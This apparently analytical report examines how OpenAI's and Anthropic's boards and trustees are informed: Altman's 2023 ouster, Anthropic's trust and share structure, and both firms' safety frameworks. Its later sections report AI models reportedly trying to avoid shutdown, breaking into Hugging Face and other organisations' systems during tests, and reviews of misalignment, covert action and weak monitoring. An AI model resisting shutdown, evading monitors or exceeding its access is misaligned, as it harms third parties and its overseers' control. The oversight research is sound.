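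The independent directors asked Sutskever to put his evidence in writing. He thinks the request probably came from D'Angelo, who asked whether he had screenshots. The resulting 52-page memo accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever sent the memo only to the three independent directors, using a disappearing email because he was afraid of a leak. He kept it from Altman because he believed Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

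OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, went through the memo with Sutskever in his deposition, and his answers are probably the most damaging evidence against the way the board worked. He had not interviewed the colleagues the memo said were involved, and could not recall any director discussing whether to do so. "It didn't occur to me," he said. He did not know whether anyone had talked to two other staff members, as the memo recommended. Its claims about how Altman and Brockman had left earlier jobs came from Murati, and he had not checked them. He called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. He also said he had since learned the importance of first-hand knowledge, and that second-hand knowledge should prompt further investigation.

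### Why the power to dismiss did not bring information

A board can punish a chief executive for hiding something only after it finds out. The threat of dismissal may even encourage concealment, because an executive who expects to be fired over bad news has a reason not to share it. OpenAI's directors therefore turned to executives who were willing to talk in private. These private accounts helped the directors make up their own minds but were very hard to use in public.

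The board needed to persuade the staff almost at once. The announcement cited a lack of candor, but staff who liked Altman would want examples. The examples were in private messages, mostly from Murati, whom the board had just made interim chief executive. Publishing them would have exposed her and revealed claims that nobody had checked.

Silicon UK's *OpenAI Reinstates Sam Altman To Board Of Directors* reports that 743 of 770 employees threatened to resign unless Altman and Brockman came back and the board stepped down. Sutskever had expected employees not to feel strongly either way. Their financial interests may have strengthened their opposition, since the dismissal coincided with a tender offer, a chance for employees to sell shares. Executives warned the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return.

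The directors had gathered little evidence of their own against Altman, and the two people who had supplied the case against him, Sutskever and Murati, were now asking for his return. Sutskever signed the letter calling for Altman's reinstatement, and later explained that he did so to keep the company from falling apart. Murati also wanted Altman back, and testified that the board's process was not transparent and could not be trusted. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, judges that Murati's own records mostly confuse her story.

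A formal demand for records might have helped. The directors could have asked for the DSB's files on GPT-4 Turbo, or for a list of Altman's outside interests, and quoted the results without revealing their sources. But Altman would have learned that they were investigating, which they were trying to avoid. A routine report on every safety review would have avoided this problem, because receiving one would not have suggested to him that the directors were investigating.

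### The WilmerHale review and Altman's answer

In December 2023 a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to examine what had happened. The firm conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the review, and the board expressed full confidence in Altman and Brockman and gave Altman back his board seat.

The summary supports Altman on several points. It states that the old board acted quickly, without a full inquiry and without letting him respond to its concerns, and that his conduct did not "mandate removal". It attributes the decision to a breakdown of trust, not to worries about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. Sutskever's evidence about the unchecked memo, given a year and a half later, fits the criticism of the board's process well.

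WilmerHale's findings were also more favorable to the old directors than the headlines suggested. The firm found that they had acted within their broad discretion and that their public statement gave their reasons accurately. Taylor, by then the board's chair, told reporters that they had acted in good faith, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*.

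The summary confirms that the directors believed Altman was not candid, but it does not settle whether he was, and OpenAI did not release the full report. The summary does not mention ChatGPT's launch, the Startup Fund or the test in India. Its finding on safety does not necessarily conflict with the description of the India test as a red flag, because directors could have thought the model was harmless and still been alarmed that a required review had not happened first.

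Taylor and Summers added in The Economist that they had found Altman forthcoming in their dealings with him. Their account deserves some weight because they were in regular contact with the company. However, it covers the months after his return, when people were watching closely how he treated the board, and is little evidence of how he behaved in the years before.

Altman disputed under oath the testimony depicting him as dishonest, according to Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*. When Molo asked whether he had misled people in business, he replied "I do not think so", according to DW. These general denials don't explain why directors learned of ChatGPT from Twitter. He was more specific about his dismissal, testifying that he told the directors it was "a terrible way to execute it" and that they answered that it was too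 late to stop (Lopatto, 2026).

Along with the summary, the new board announced a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, new governance guidelines, more committees and an anonymous hotline for staff and contractors. The conflict policy is relevant to the complaint about the Startup Fund, and the hotline could help an employee in Murati's position. The board did not announce any requirement to tell directors about a launch or a missed safety review.

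Toner and McCauley argued in The Economist in 2024 that self-governance could not reliably withstand the pressure of profit, and McCauley told the court that OpenAI's failures were a reason for stronger government regulation. Their experience shows that a board needs more than a mission and the power to dismiss the chief executive. It is weaker evidence that internal oversight can never work, because this board did not have dependable reports.

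### What the trial decided

On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found for OpenAI. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that they found Musk had brought both his claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, too late. The time limit was three years. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

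The jurors therefore never ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission or on what Altman had told the directors. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman fight heads to appeal with core claims untested* describes the position after the verdict. An appeal might revive Musk's claims, but they concern the charity's assets and purpose, so a court could decide them without deciding whether Altman misled his board.

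## What Anthropic's trustees and directors are told, 2023 to 2026

During OpenAI's board crisis in November 2023, Anthropic's investors and customers repeatedly asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. He told them it couldn't, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. In TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had talked to Anthropic while it was designing its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), said she thought it could. Israel and Hadfield were discussing whether a board might suddenly dismiss a chief executive, not whether the directors or trustees would know enough to judge one.

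### One share and most of the board

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Its purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published in 2023, explains that although the directors of such a company may legally consider the public, only shareholders can elect, remove or sue them. Anthropic therefore created a new kind of shareholder, a trust with five trustees who have no financial stake in the company and must use their powers to serve its public purpose.

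The trust's power comes from a special class of stock called Class T, which now consists of a single share. The share generally lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the directors, but carries no right to profits and no vote on other shareholder matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October before selling shares to the public.

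Anthropic said in 2023 that it did not expect trustees to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. A spokesperson told TheWrap that the trust could not remove the chief executive, the president or any other employee, even after it had chosen most of the board.

The trust has been slow to fill its seats. It planned to elect its first director in September 2023, but the announcement came only in May 2024, according to AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), reports that shortly before the listing, one of the trust's four seats on the seven-seat board had been empty since a director resigned in May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three by other shareholders. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, as he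 presumably would in a vote on his own job.

The trust's majority may be conditional even when every seat is filled. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust elects three directors outright and nominates a seventh, who could hold the deciding vote. The board's nominating committee must consent before anyone can appoint or remove that director, and the founders will probably control the committee. Head Topics compiled its account from a CTV News report, and The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) simply gives the trust four of seven seats. But a consent rule would explain why the S-1 says the trust "generally" has its powers. If the rule exists, the trustees can replace only three directors on their own, one short of a majority.

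Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister, sits on the nominating committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on that committee, but as The Standard explains, Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company". An executive can therefore help decide who fills the seat that the trust needs for a majority.

### Notice under the charter

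Anthropic's public charter entitles the trust to advance notice of certain actions. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023) describes these as key board actions that may materially affect the company's business or organization. Morley, Berger and Simmerman all helped design the trust as Anthropic's outside lawyers, so they know the documents well but are not neutral about them.

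Two examples from the charter, according to loops, are the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the shares. An earlier version of the charter gave the trust five calendar days to intervene before Anthropic sold or transferred stock with at least half the votes, as *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* reported in 2024. That is very little time for trustees to understand a deal, agree that it is bad and get the directors to stop it. Anthropic has since amended the charter, so the period may have changed.

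Both examples are about who will own the company or possess its models, so a training run or internal deployment would not trigger either one. The lawyers' description also covers only actions by the board, so executives who start a dangerous project without asking the board may not owe the trustees any notice.

### The right to ask

The trustees probably have a better source in a separate agreement with the company. According to Morley and colleagues, they can request any information or resources "reasonably appropriate to the accomplishment of the Trust's purpose". Because that purpose is the responsible development of AI, a trustee could fairly ask for an unreleased model's test results or a list of every model that staff are using. The right to resources could be just as useful if it lets trustees use staff time or expert help to understand the answers.

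Anthropic can refuse some requests. The lawyers' examples of reasons are protecting confidential customer information and avoiding clearly unreasonable expense or effort that far outweighs the benefit to the trust. Neither would be a good reason to hide a training run, but the agreement may allow other reasons, such as security. Their description dates from 2023, and the terms may have changed since.

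If the company wrongly refused a request, the trustees would presumably have to sue for breach of contract or persuade a director to ask for the same material.

A third document, the Trust Agreement, sets the trust's internal rules. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, but they must consult the directors and the chief executive about appointments. The company can go to court to enforce the trust, and so can groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough. The 2024 post on the charter raised the concern that this provision was a loophole for controlling the trustees. Its writer later passed on unverified advice that the provision is a normal feature of Delaware law and matters only if the trustees break the rules.

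The full text would help settle such questions, but Anthropic had not published it as of 7 October 2026. loops reports that a Voting Agreement was also unpublished and might restrict whom the trust can choose as directors. loops thought Anthropic might publish both documents as part of the listing.

| Basis | What it gives trustees | What outsiders could read in early October 2026 | Main weakness |
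|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | Advance notice of certain major actions | The full text | Training and internal use may not count |
| Access agreement | Information and resources on request | The lawyers' 2023 summary | Trustees have to know what to ask for |
| Trust Agreement | Rules on appointments, terms and changes to the trust | Descriptions by Anthropic and its lawyers | Outsiders cannot judge how secure the trust is |
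| Custom | Meetings with leaders and chances to advise them | Press reports and company statements | Leaders can stop without breaking a rule |

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, adds some reports to trustees.

### Regular meetings and the Mythos release

Anthropic describes the trustees as advisers to the board and leadership on maximizing the benefits of advanced AI and reducing its risks. According to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*, they advise on major decisions. The Financial Times reported that trustees get advance notice of major actions such as model launches and meet leadership as often as every other week, according to a summary by the data company Dealroom.

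Meetings every two weeks would be far better than quarterly reviews. At that rate, the trustees could have met three times during the six weeks of internal use before Claude Mythos Preview's system card came out. But "as often as" gives the highest frequency, which may not be the usual one, and the trustees would still have depended on leaders to mention the model.

The charter clearly covers some transfers of models, but the company may be giving the trustees notice of launches only as a courtesy. If so, its leaders could stop giving notice during a dispute, when the trustees would need it most. The trustees could then make formal requests under the access agreement, which would at least force the company to answer or refuse.

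The trustees also reportedly encouraged Anthropic to limit the release of Mythos, but this is thin evidence that overseers used what they had been told. The press account does not show when the trustees first heard about the model, what test results they saw or whether they changed anyone's mind. The model's hacking skills also gave Anthropic a strong reason of its own to restrict access. And trustees can give useful advice about a release without having known about the internal use before it.

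### What the trust's directors can find out

Unlike trustees, directors have a legal right to company records. According to loops, the trust appointed both members of the board's safety and risk committee, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell. Anthropic did not say who had appointed Liddell, so loops inferred it by elimination. If that is right, the directors most directly responsible for safety were chosen by trustees who have no financial interest in the company.

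A trustee who is worried about a project can raise it with a director, who can demand the records. This is probably the best feature of the design. OpenAI's directors had similar legal rights in 2023, but nobody above them was responsible for asking whether they used those rights.

The Standard's account of the S-1 does not mention any reports that management must give the committee. Without such a duty, the committee's two part-time members, one of whom also runs a large drug company, would have to find problems by asking about them.

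Much of what trustees and directors need to ask about will be internal. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as a plan to "close the loop", meaning to use AI to build better AI, and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. A committee that hears only about launches would miss much of this work.

The S-1 makes it harder for directors to claim nobody warned them. Its risk section is about 94 pages long, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Anthropic tells investors that its models may act in "unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways", and that a catastrophic incident could cause more damage than the company could insure against. Some models have reportedly tried to avoid being shut down. A plaintiff could use these warnings to argue that model safety is mission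 critical.

Trustees can read the same warnings, but these are general and don't identify recent misbehavior by particular models. Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic plays down the danger quite a lot in the filing because it wants to look like a normal company. Trustees would be unwise to rely on the filing instead of asking their own questions.

### Are these the right trustees?

A trustee without a financial stake can recommend delaying a profitable model without losing any money. The argument for having such trustees has become stronger as the sums involved have grown. Dario Amodei held about 245 million shares on 30 September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. They were worth about $20 billion at the offering price of $83. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which weakens the incentive but does not remove the pressure to succeed. The company has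 also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure.

Anthropic warns investors that its public purpose could lead it to delay or give up business opportunities, NDTV Profit reports. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told reporters that the real test would come when the public benefit became costly. Her other point, that people immersed in Silicon Valley might not even ask the right questions about how to measure that benefit, is a good reason to appoint outsiders.

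Trustees from outside the company have other jobs and may not know enough about AI. Four of the first five trustees headed other organizations, and the fifth had founded one. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* identified two of the five, Jason Matheny and Paul Christiano, as the trust's AI safety experts. Both had left by May 2024, and the trust had replaced neither by the end of that month.

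By October 2026 the trustees included Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, the national security expert Richard Fontaine and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. The chair was Neil "Buddy" Shah, a leader in global health. Mowshowitz calls the LTBT "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", which seems fair. With these backgrounds, the trustees may be very good at noticing that an executive is avoiding a question, but they are less likely to notice that a technical report has left out the most important test.

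Expert staff who work for the trustees could make up for much of this. The access agreement covers resources as well as information, so it may already allow the trustees to ask for such staff. But staff on loan from the company would still report to its managers, so the trustees would be better off with a small team that the managers could not dismiss.

### Overruling the trust

In 2023 there were three ways to change the trust's powers. The trustees could agree on a change with the shareholders or, until the trust gained its board majority, with the directors. A large enough supermajority of shareholders could also make changes without the trustees. Anthropic called this a "failsafe" and argued that an experimental structure needed one. The required supermajority would increase as the company gained experience and the stakes rose.

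Critics objected that outsiders could not judge the failsafe without knowing how large the supermajority had to be and who held the votes. The company replied in 2024 that Amazon and Google, its biggest backers, held no voting shares and so would not count toward the supermajority. The charter also gave the trust some protection, because changing its terms on the trust required at least 75% of the board, but this did not necessarily cover changes made under the unpublished Trust Agreement. Two years later, loops found nothing in the charter that let other shareholders override the trust, and concluded that any such mechanism must be in the trust's own documents.

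Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 after an offering that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The listing gave the seven co-founders a single Class F share with 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of directors the trust does not choose. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that a majority of the founders decides how to vote the share, so four people can control the outcome. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that the founders keep the same voting power even if they sell their other shares or the company issues more.

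Employees other than the founders received Class E stock, which votes only on certain matters. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and this group includes the executives whom the trustees are supposed to oversee. This is a significant change from the failsafe that Anthropic described in 2023, which protected investors from trustees who misused their power.

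Employees could restrain the founders, since those who care about safety might refuse to help weaken the trust. But OpenAI's staff sided with Altman in 2023. If Anthropic's trustees challenged the founders on the basis of confidential information, they, like OpenAI's board, would need to persuade employees without revealing it, and many of those employees own shares.

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told reporters that the trust can hold Anthropic accountable on matters such as safety only up to a point. The trust still has some influence even though others can overrule it, because removing it would attract attention, especially at a listed company, and the trustees could publicly explain their objections if confidentiality rules allowed. Their case would be much stronger if they had already asked for the relevant records and been refused.

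The listing also makes it riskier to share information informally. News of an unreleased model could now move Anthropic's share price, so its lawyers have a new reason to limit who hears about it and when. The trustees have no Anthropic shares to trade, but they could still leak the news. Clear written terms would help because they could require the trustees to keep information confidential without leaving each disclosure to management's discretion.

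The founders' control could eventually end. If, for 90 days in a row, fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds the Class F share, a 450-day transition begins, according to International Business Times. Anthropic then cancels the Class F and Class E shares without paying for them. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. By then the trustees would be dealing mostly with executives who had not helped create the trust and might see less reason to meet them every other week.

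## Who reports to whom under the companies' safety frameworks, 2023 to 2026

A safety framework can require in writing that overseers be told some of what they would otherwise learn informally. It can name who tests a model, who receives the results and who decides what happens next. OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks both normally leave that decision to management. OpenAI lets a board committee review the decision, while Anthropic sends its directors and trustees the full assessment, usually after the chief executive has approved it.

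### An internal model at OpenAI

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) tracks three dangerous abilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. The framework covers a coding agent built only for OpenAI's own staff if the agent represents "a substantial increase in the capability frontier". In doubtful cases the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group of OpenAI leaders, decides whether the framework applies, but only if someone brings the case to it.

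Staff run automated tests on the model and send the results to the SAG in a Capabilities Report. The SAG can then decide whether the model has crossed a danger threshold or ask for deeper tests, such as attacks by human experts. A model crosses the "High" threshold if it makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and the "Critical" threshold if it could create a new kind of threat. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. One sign of a Critical model is that it lets OpenAI make a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time needed in 2024, and keep up that pace for several months.

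If the agent crosses a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report listing the ways the harm could happen, the protections against each and the remaining risk. The SAG judges whether the protections are good enough and sends a recommendation to the chief executive or a delegate, who makes the final decision. Management can also decide without the SAG, which cannot "filibuster". Management appoints the SAG's chair and members to one-year terms, so a member who keeps objecting may not be reappointed.

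The safeguards the framework requires for internal use vary by type of risk. If a model has High cyber capability, the company must have safeguards against the model's misbehavior before deploying it internally at large scale. For a model that reaches High by speeding up AI research, the framework lists only security controls, even though such a model would do most of its work inside the company.

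No step in this process sends either report to the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) before management decides. The framework lets the SSC review decisions and require reports, and the board can reverse a decision. The framework also says the SSC "will be given visibility into processes", which is different from receiving a particular test result.

The SSC's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the committee had twice formally asked for a release to be delayed. He added that its requests for more data before a final review had delayed other models, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring. This is good evidence that information reached the committee in time to affect some releases. We can infer little from it about models that OpenAI uses only internally, because they may never have a final release review.

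OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from 2023, was in one respect better suited to ongoing projects than the current version. It required the Preparedness team to send the Safety Advisory Group regular reports with the latest evidence and any changes needed to plan ahead. The current version ties most reporting to particular deployments. Regular reports may be less detailed about a model than deployment reports, but they can mention models that nobody is planning to deploy yet.

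### Astra and the missing Critical standard

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes how the process flagged a model, Astra, before its release. A few days of tests, together with expert assessments, showed significant advances in hacking. On 6 August 2026 the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical capabilities, and it announced this the next day.

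However, the framework did not yet specify safeguards for a Critical model. OpenAI had expected to write them before any model reached that level, and had promised to halt further development of a Critical model until it had written them. Not For Private Gain reports that the company paused some training and testing, then restarted its largest training run on 28 August. The group complains that OpenAI was improvising safeguards that should already have existed. A director could not have checked that month whether Astra's protections met the framework's standard, because the framework did not have one.

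On 18 August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it was strengthening monitoring and containment at every stage of training. It cited Astra and a July breach in which other OpenAI models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework.

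In September, Not For Private Gain found that the April 2025 text was still in force. OpenAI had promised to review it at least once a year, though a review need not lead to changes. The text also predates the restructuring, so it describes the SSC as a committee of "the OpenAI Board". OpenAI now has two boards, and the SSC is a committee of the nonprofit's board. This error matters more than it would in most documents because this one is supposed to set out whom staff answer to.

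### OpenAI's second framework

On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) had introduced a separate document for regulators. The *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company complies with California's law on advanced AI and the European Union's code of practice. It applies to models deployed externally, and "in some cases internally" where the risk is that a model gets around human oversight. It might therefore cover the hypothetical coding agent if staff feared it would evade their monitoring, but probably not if they feared a colleague would use it to write malware.

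Not For Private Gain calls the newer framework a watered-down version of the older one. It points out that the newer framework largely covers models deployed externally, while the older one also applies to internal models. It adds that the newer framework lacks three of the older one's commitments:

- to stop developing a model that reaches a Critical threshold
- to work with outside testers
- to make the SAG responsible for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are enough

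The complaint about outside testers is the weakest, because the Preparedness Framework promises outside testing only when OpenAI considers it warranted and feasible. The complaint about internal models is stronger. California can penalize OpenAI for breaking the Frontier Governance Framework, so the company has more legal reason to follow its rules on released models than its voluntary rules on internal ones.

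OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" and includes internal practices that go beyond current law. There is a decent argument for keeping two documents, because a company that could be fined for missing any safety goal it published would probably publish easier goals. But directors who want to enforce the rules on a live project then have to rely on the Preparedness Framework, which management can change without their approval. The SAG only recommends changes to it.

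The newer framework gives directors little extra information about individual models. OpenAI must present material changes in the framework to the SSC and to the board of its Irish subsidiary, which oversees these risks for European purposes. After a safety incident, staff notify "appropriate internal teams" and, where the law requires it, the authorities. The framework doesn't list the SSC among those they must tell, although OpenAI's separate incident plan may. For deployment decisions, the newer framework refers readers to the Preparedness Framework.

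Anthropic has also written a second framework, for regulators. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin, whose criticisms appear in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says Anthropic was the first company to do so and that the document contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. Dario Amodei answered Calvin's broader complaints by citing costly safety decisions, such as delaying Mythos, and the company's extensive reports. Those reports cover some internal models, but under the company's voluntary policy.

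### The same model at Anthropic

If Anthropic built the coding agent, its own experts would assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, and colleagues would review it for gaps and weak reasoning. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, the report and this internal feedback go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. The two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about the model. "Following approval", they must "promptly share" their decisions, the report and the feedback with the board and the LTBT.

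The internal feedback may be the most useful part of what Anthropic's overseers receive. A finished report can make a disputed judgment look settled, but trustees who also receive the criticism can see who disagreed and ask why management went ahead. However, the overseers normally receive this material after the decision. OpenAI's framework has no similar duty to send objections to the board.

The one exception is that both the board and the LTBT must approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already create much of the danger. This gives the trustees a veto rather than just a right to notice. But management writes the report, so it has a lot of influence over whether that argument plays a "major role".

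Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. A report must cover an internal model only if the company decides the model could pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones, either by pursuing goals its makers did not intend or by automating research. Any model doing large-scale, fully autonomous research automatically qualifies. Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis of such a model within 30 days of deciding it qualifies. In the earlier hypothetical, staff began using a model on 1 April. If the company decided on 20 April that it qualified, the analysis would be due on 20 May, seven weeks after the first use.

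The trustees may hear sooner, because Anthropic has had to brief them regularly on matters including model training, test results and safeguards since version 3.2 of its policy took effect on 29 April 2026. This helps fill a gap in the company's charter, which might not require any notice of a training run. The policy doesn't set an interval for the briefings or require one before a run begins, so a trustee could still learn about a project later than would be most useful.

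The RSO approves development and deployment decisions, interprets the policy and receives reports that the company has broken it, and these jobs could conflict. In version 2.2 of the policy, from May 2025, the company promised staff an anonymous way to report violations to the RSO. The current policy also lets them go to at least one executive who does not report to the RSO, and complaints about the RSO go to at least one director.

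The board also receives quarterly updates on noncompliance reports, including those the company could not substantiate. This is a good rule because it lets directors question why management rejected a warning. But the board gets prompt notice of a report only if the company has substantiated it and found a material safety risk. A warning about a live project could therefore take up to three months to reach the board if managers are still investigating it or have wrongly dismissed it.

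### How Anthropic's policy changed

Under the first version of Anthropic's policy, in 2023, the board was expected to approve evaluations in advance. Anthropic dropped this in 2024 because its best tests were changing too often. It also extended the time between full assessments from three months to six. Anthropic (2026) records that it had finished one round three days late, and argues that the shorter interval led to rushed work. These reasons are practical, but the changes gave directors less say over the tests and meant they could wait longer for the results.

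Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026, introduced Risk Reports. It also dropped the company's promise to keep the risk from its models acceptable regardless of what its rivals did. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, argues that honesty about such limits is better than a promise the company would not keep. GovAI values the new reports but points out that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

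Until July, Anthropic promised the unredacted report to all employees with regular security clearance. Under version 3.4, it promises the report to at least 200 and gives the others a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic says some information is sensitive enough to need "greater internal compartmentalization", especially as the company grows. Two hundred readers is still a lot, and some of them may notice if the report leaves out something important. That depends on who they are, and the policy doesn't say how Anthropic chooses them.

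Directors had to approve that change, after consultation with the LTBT, because the board approves every revision of Anthropic's policy.

| | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers an assessment | A covered deployment, or a chosen point during development | Mostly external deployment | Three- to six-month cycle, plus some individual models |
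| Who receives it | The SAG, which advises management | The SAG may advise | Chief executive and RSO, then board and LTBT |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a delegate | Refers to the Preparedness Framework | Chief executive and RSO |
| Internal models | Major new agents; models near or at Critical | Some, if they might evade oversight | Those the company judges significantly riskier |
| Board's role | SSC can demand reports and review decisions | SSC sees material changes to the framework | Notice after approval; must approve some reports |
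| Staff access | Summary on request, with limits | No separate rule | Full report for at least 200; minimal redactions for other cleared staff |

Other developers may copy these arrangements. OpenAI acknowledges that its two types of report parallel Anthropic's and that Meta's framework influenced which risks it tracks. GovAI hopes that other companies will adopt Risk Reports but worries that they will use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises. Few frameworks covered board oversight in 2025, so many companies had few promises about it to weaken.

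### Are the reports any good?

A report can mislead the board even if it arrives on time. Outside reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports are a rare check on this, because the reviewers have read unpublished versions.

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research. METR found that the report did not adequately support the conclusion about the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. Anthropic planned changes in response, and METR updated its review to account for them. If Anthropic followed the order of steps in its current policy, its directors and trustees had already received the weaker version, which management had approved.

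The August report makes a longer argument about misalignment, meaning that a model pursues goals its makers did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that the company's models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that the known misalignment should do little harm, and that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behavior is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It adds that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit much of the remaining danger. It also lists ways it could be wrong, such as models recognizing tests more often than Anthropic believes.

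Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, checked this argument for METR. They worked only from the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

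The reason for a "low" risk rating matters more to a director than the rating itself. Limited capability is a good reason to be reassured about the current model, but the next one may be more capable. A board told only the rating might assume that the safeguards were working well and approve a more capable model on the same basis.

The internal version also included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold them. Its policy requires it to disclose that a redaction exists, but readers can't tell from that whether the missing material is reassuring or alarming. Directors and trustees should have had the examples if they received the full report, as the policy requires, but anyone who relied on the public version would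 have had too favorable a view of the monitoring.

Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes after the company commented but kept their conclusions. Anthropic also announced terms that give independent evaluators more access than these reviewers had.

METR had much deeper access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, which drew on a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the early warning threshold for automated research.

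Disagreements about thresholds affect who gets to check the report. If the public report is heavily redacted and Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed its main threshold for automated research, it must arrange a full external review. One way to cross that threshold is for AI to plausibly account for a doubling in the pace of progress. On 8 July the company clarified that a model doesn't cross it if the overall pace is steady or slowing, even if progress would be much slower without AI. It said the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and has been hard to define. METR's early warning may not be the same test, but METR's doubts show why the company's own judgment is a weak trigger for outside scrutiny. Since April, the trustees have been able to get around this problem by requesting an external review themselves.

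External review also comes late. Anthropic must send its report to outside reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the LTBT, and it asks the reviewers to comment within 30 days. It hopes eventually to have the reviews finished before the board and the LTBT read the report. The reviews of the August report appeared in October and November, more than three months after the date when the models it covered were current.

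### What management itself missed

Some information doesn't reach the board because management doesn't have it. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, staff gathering transcripts for METR came across a set the search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

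The February Risk Report covered that model, but the directors could not have learned about the incident from it because the company discovered the incident six months later. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using Claude to examine the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, and found no other cases as serious. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. That may make their behavior less alarming, but the failure to notice it is just as alarming.

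A mistake in the company's search came to light only because an outsider needed the underlying records. It could have happened without anyone hiding anything. Directors who asked only for a summary of the search would have received one with the same mistake.

### METR's look inside four companies

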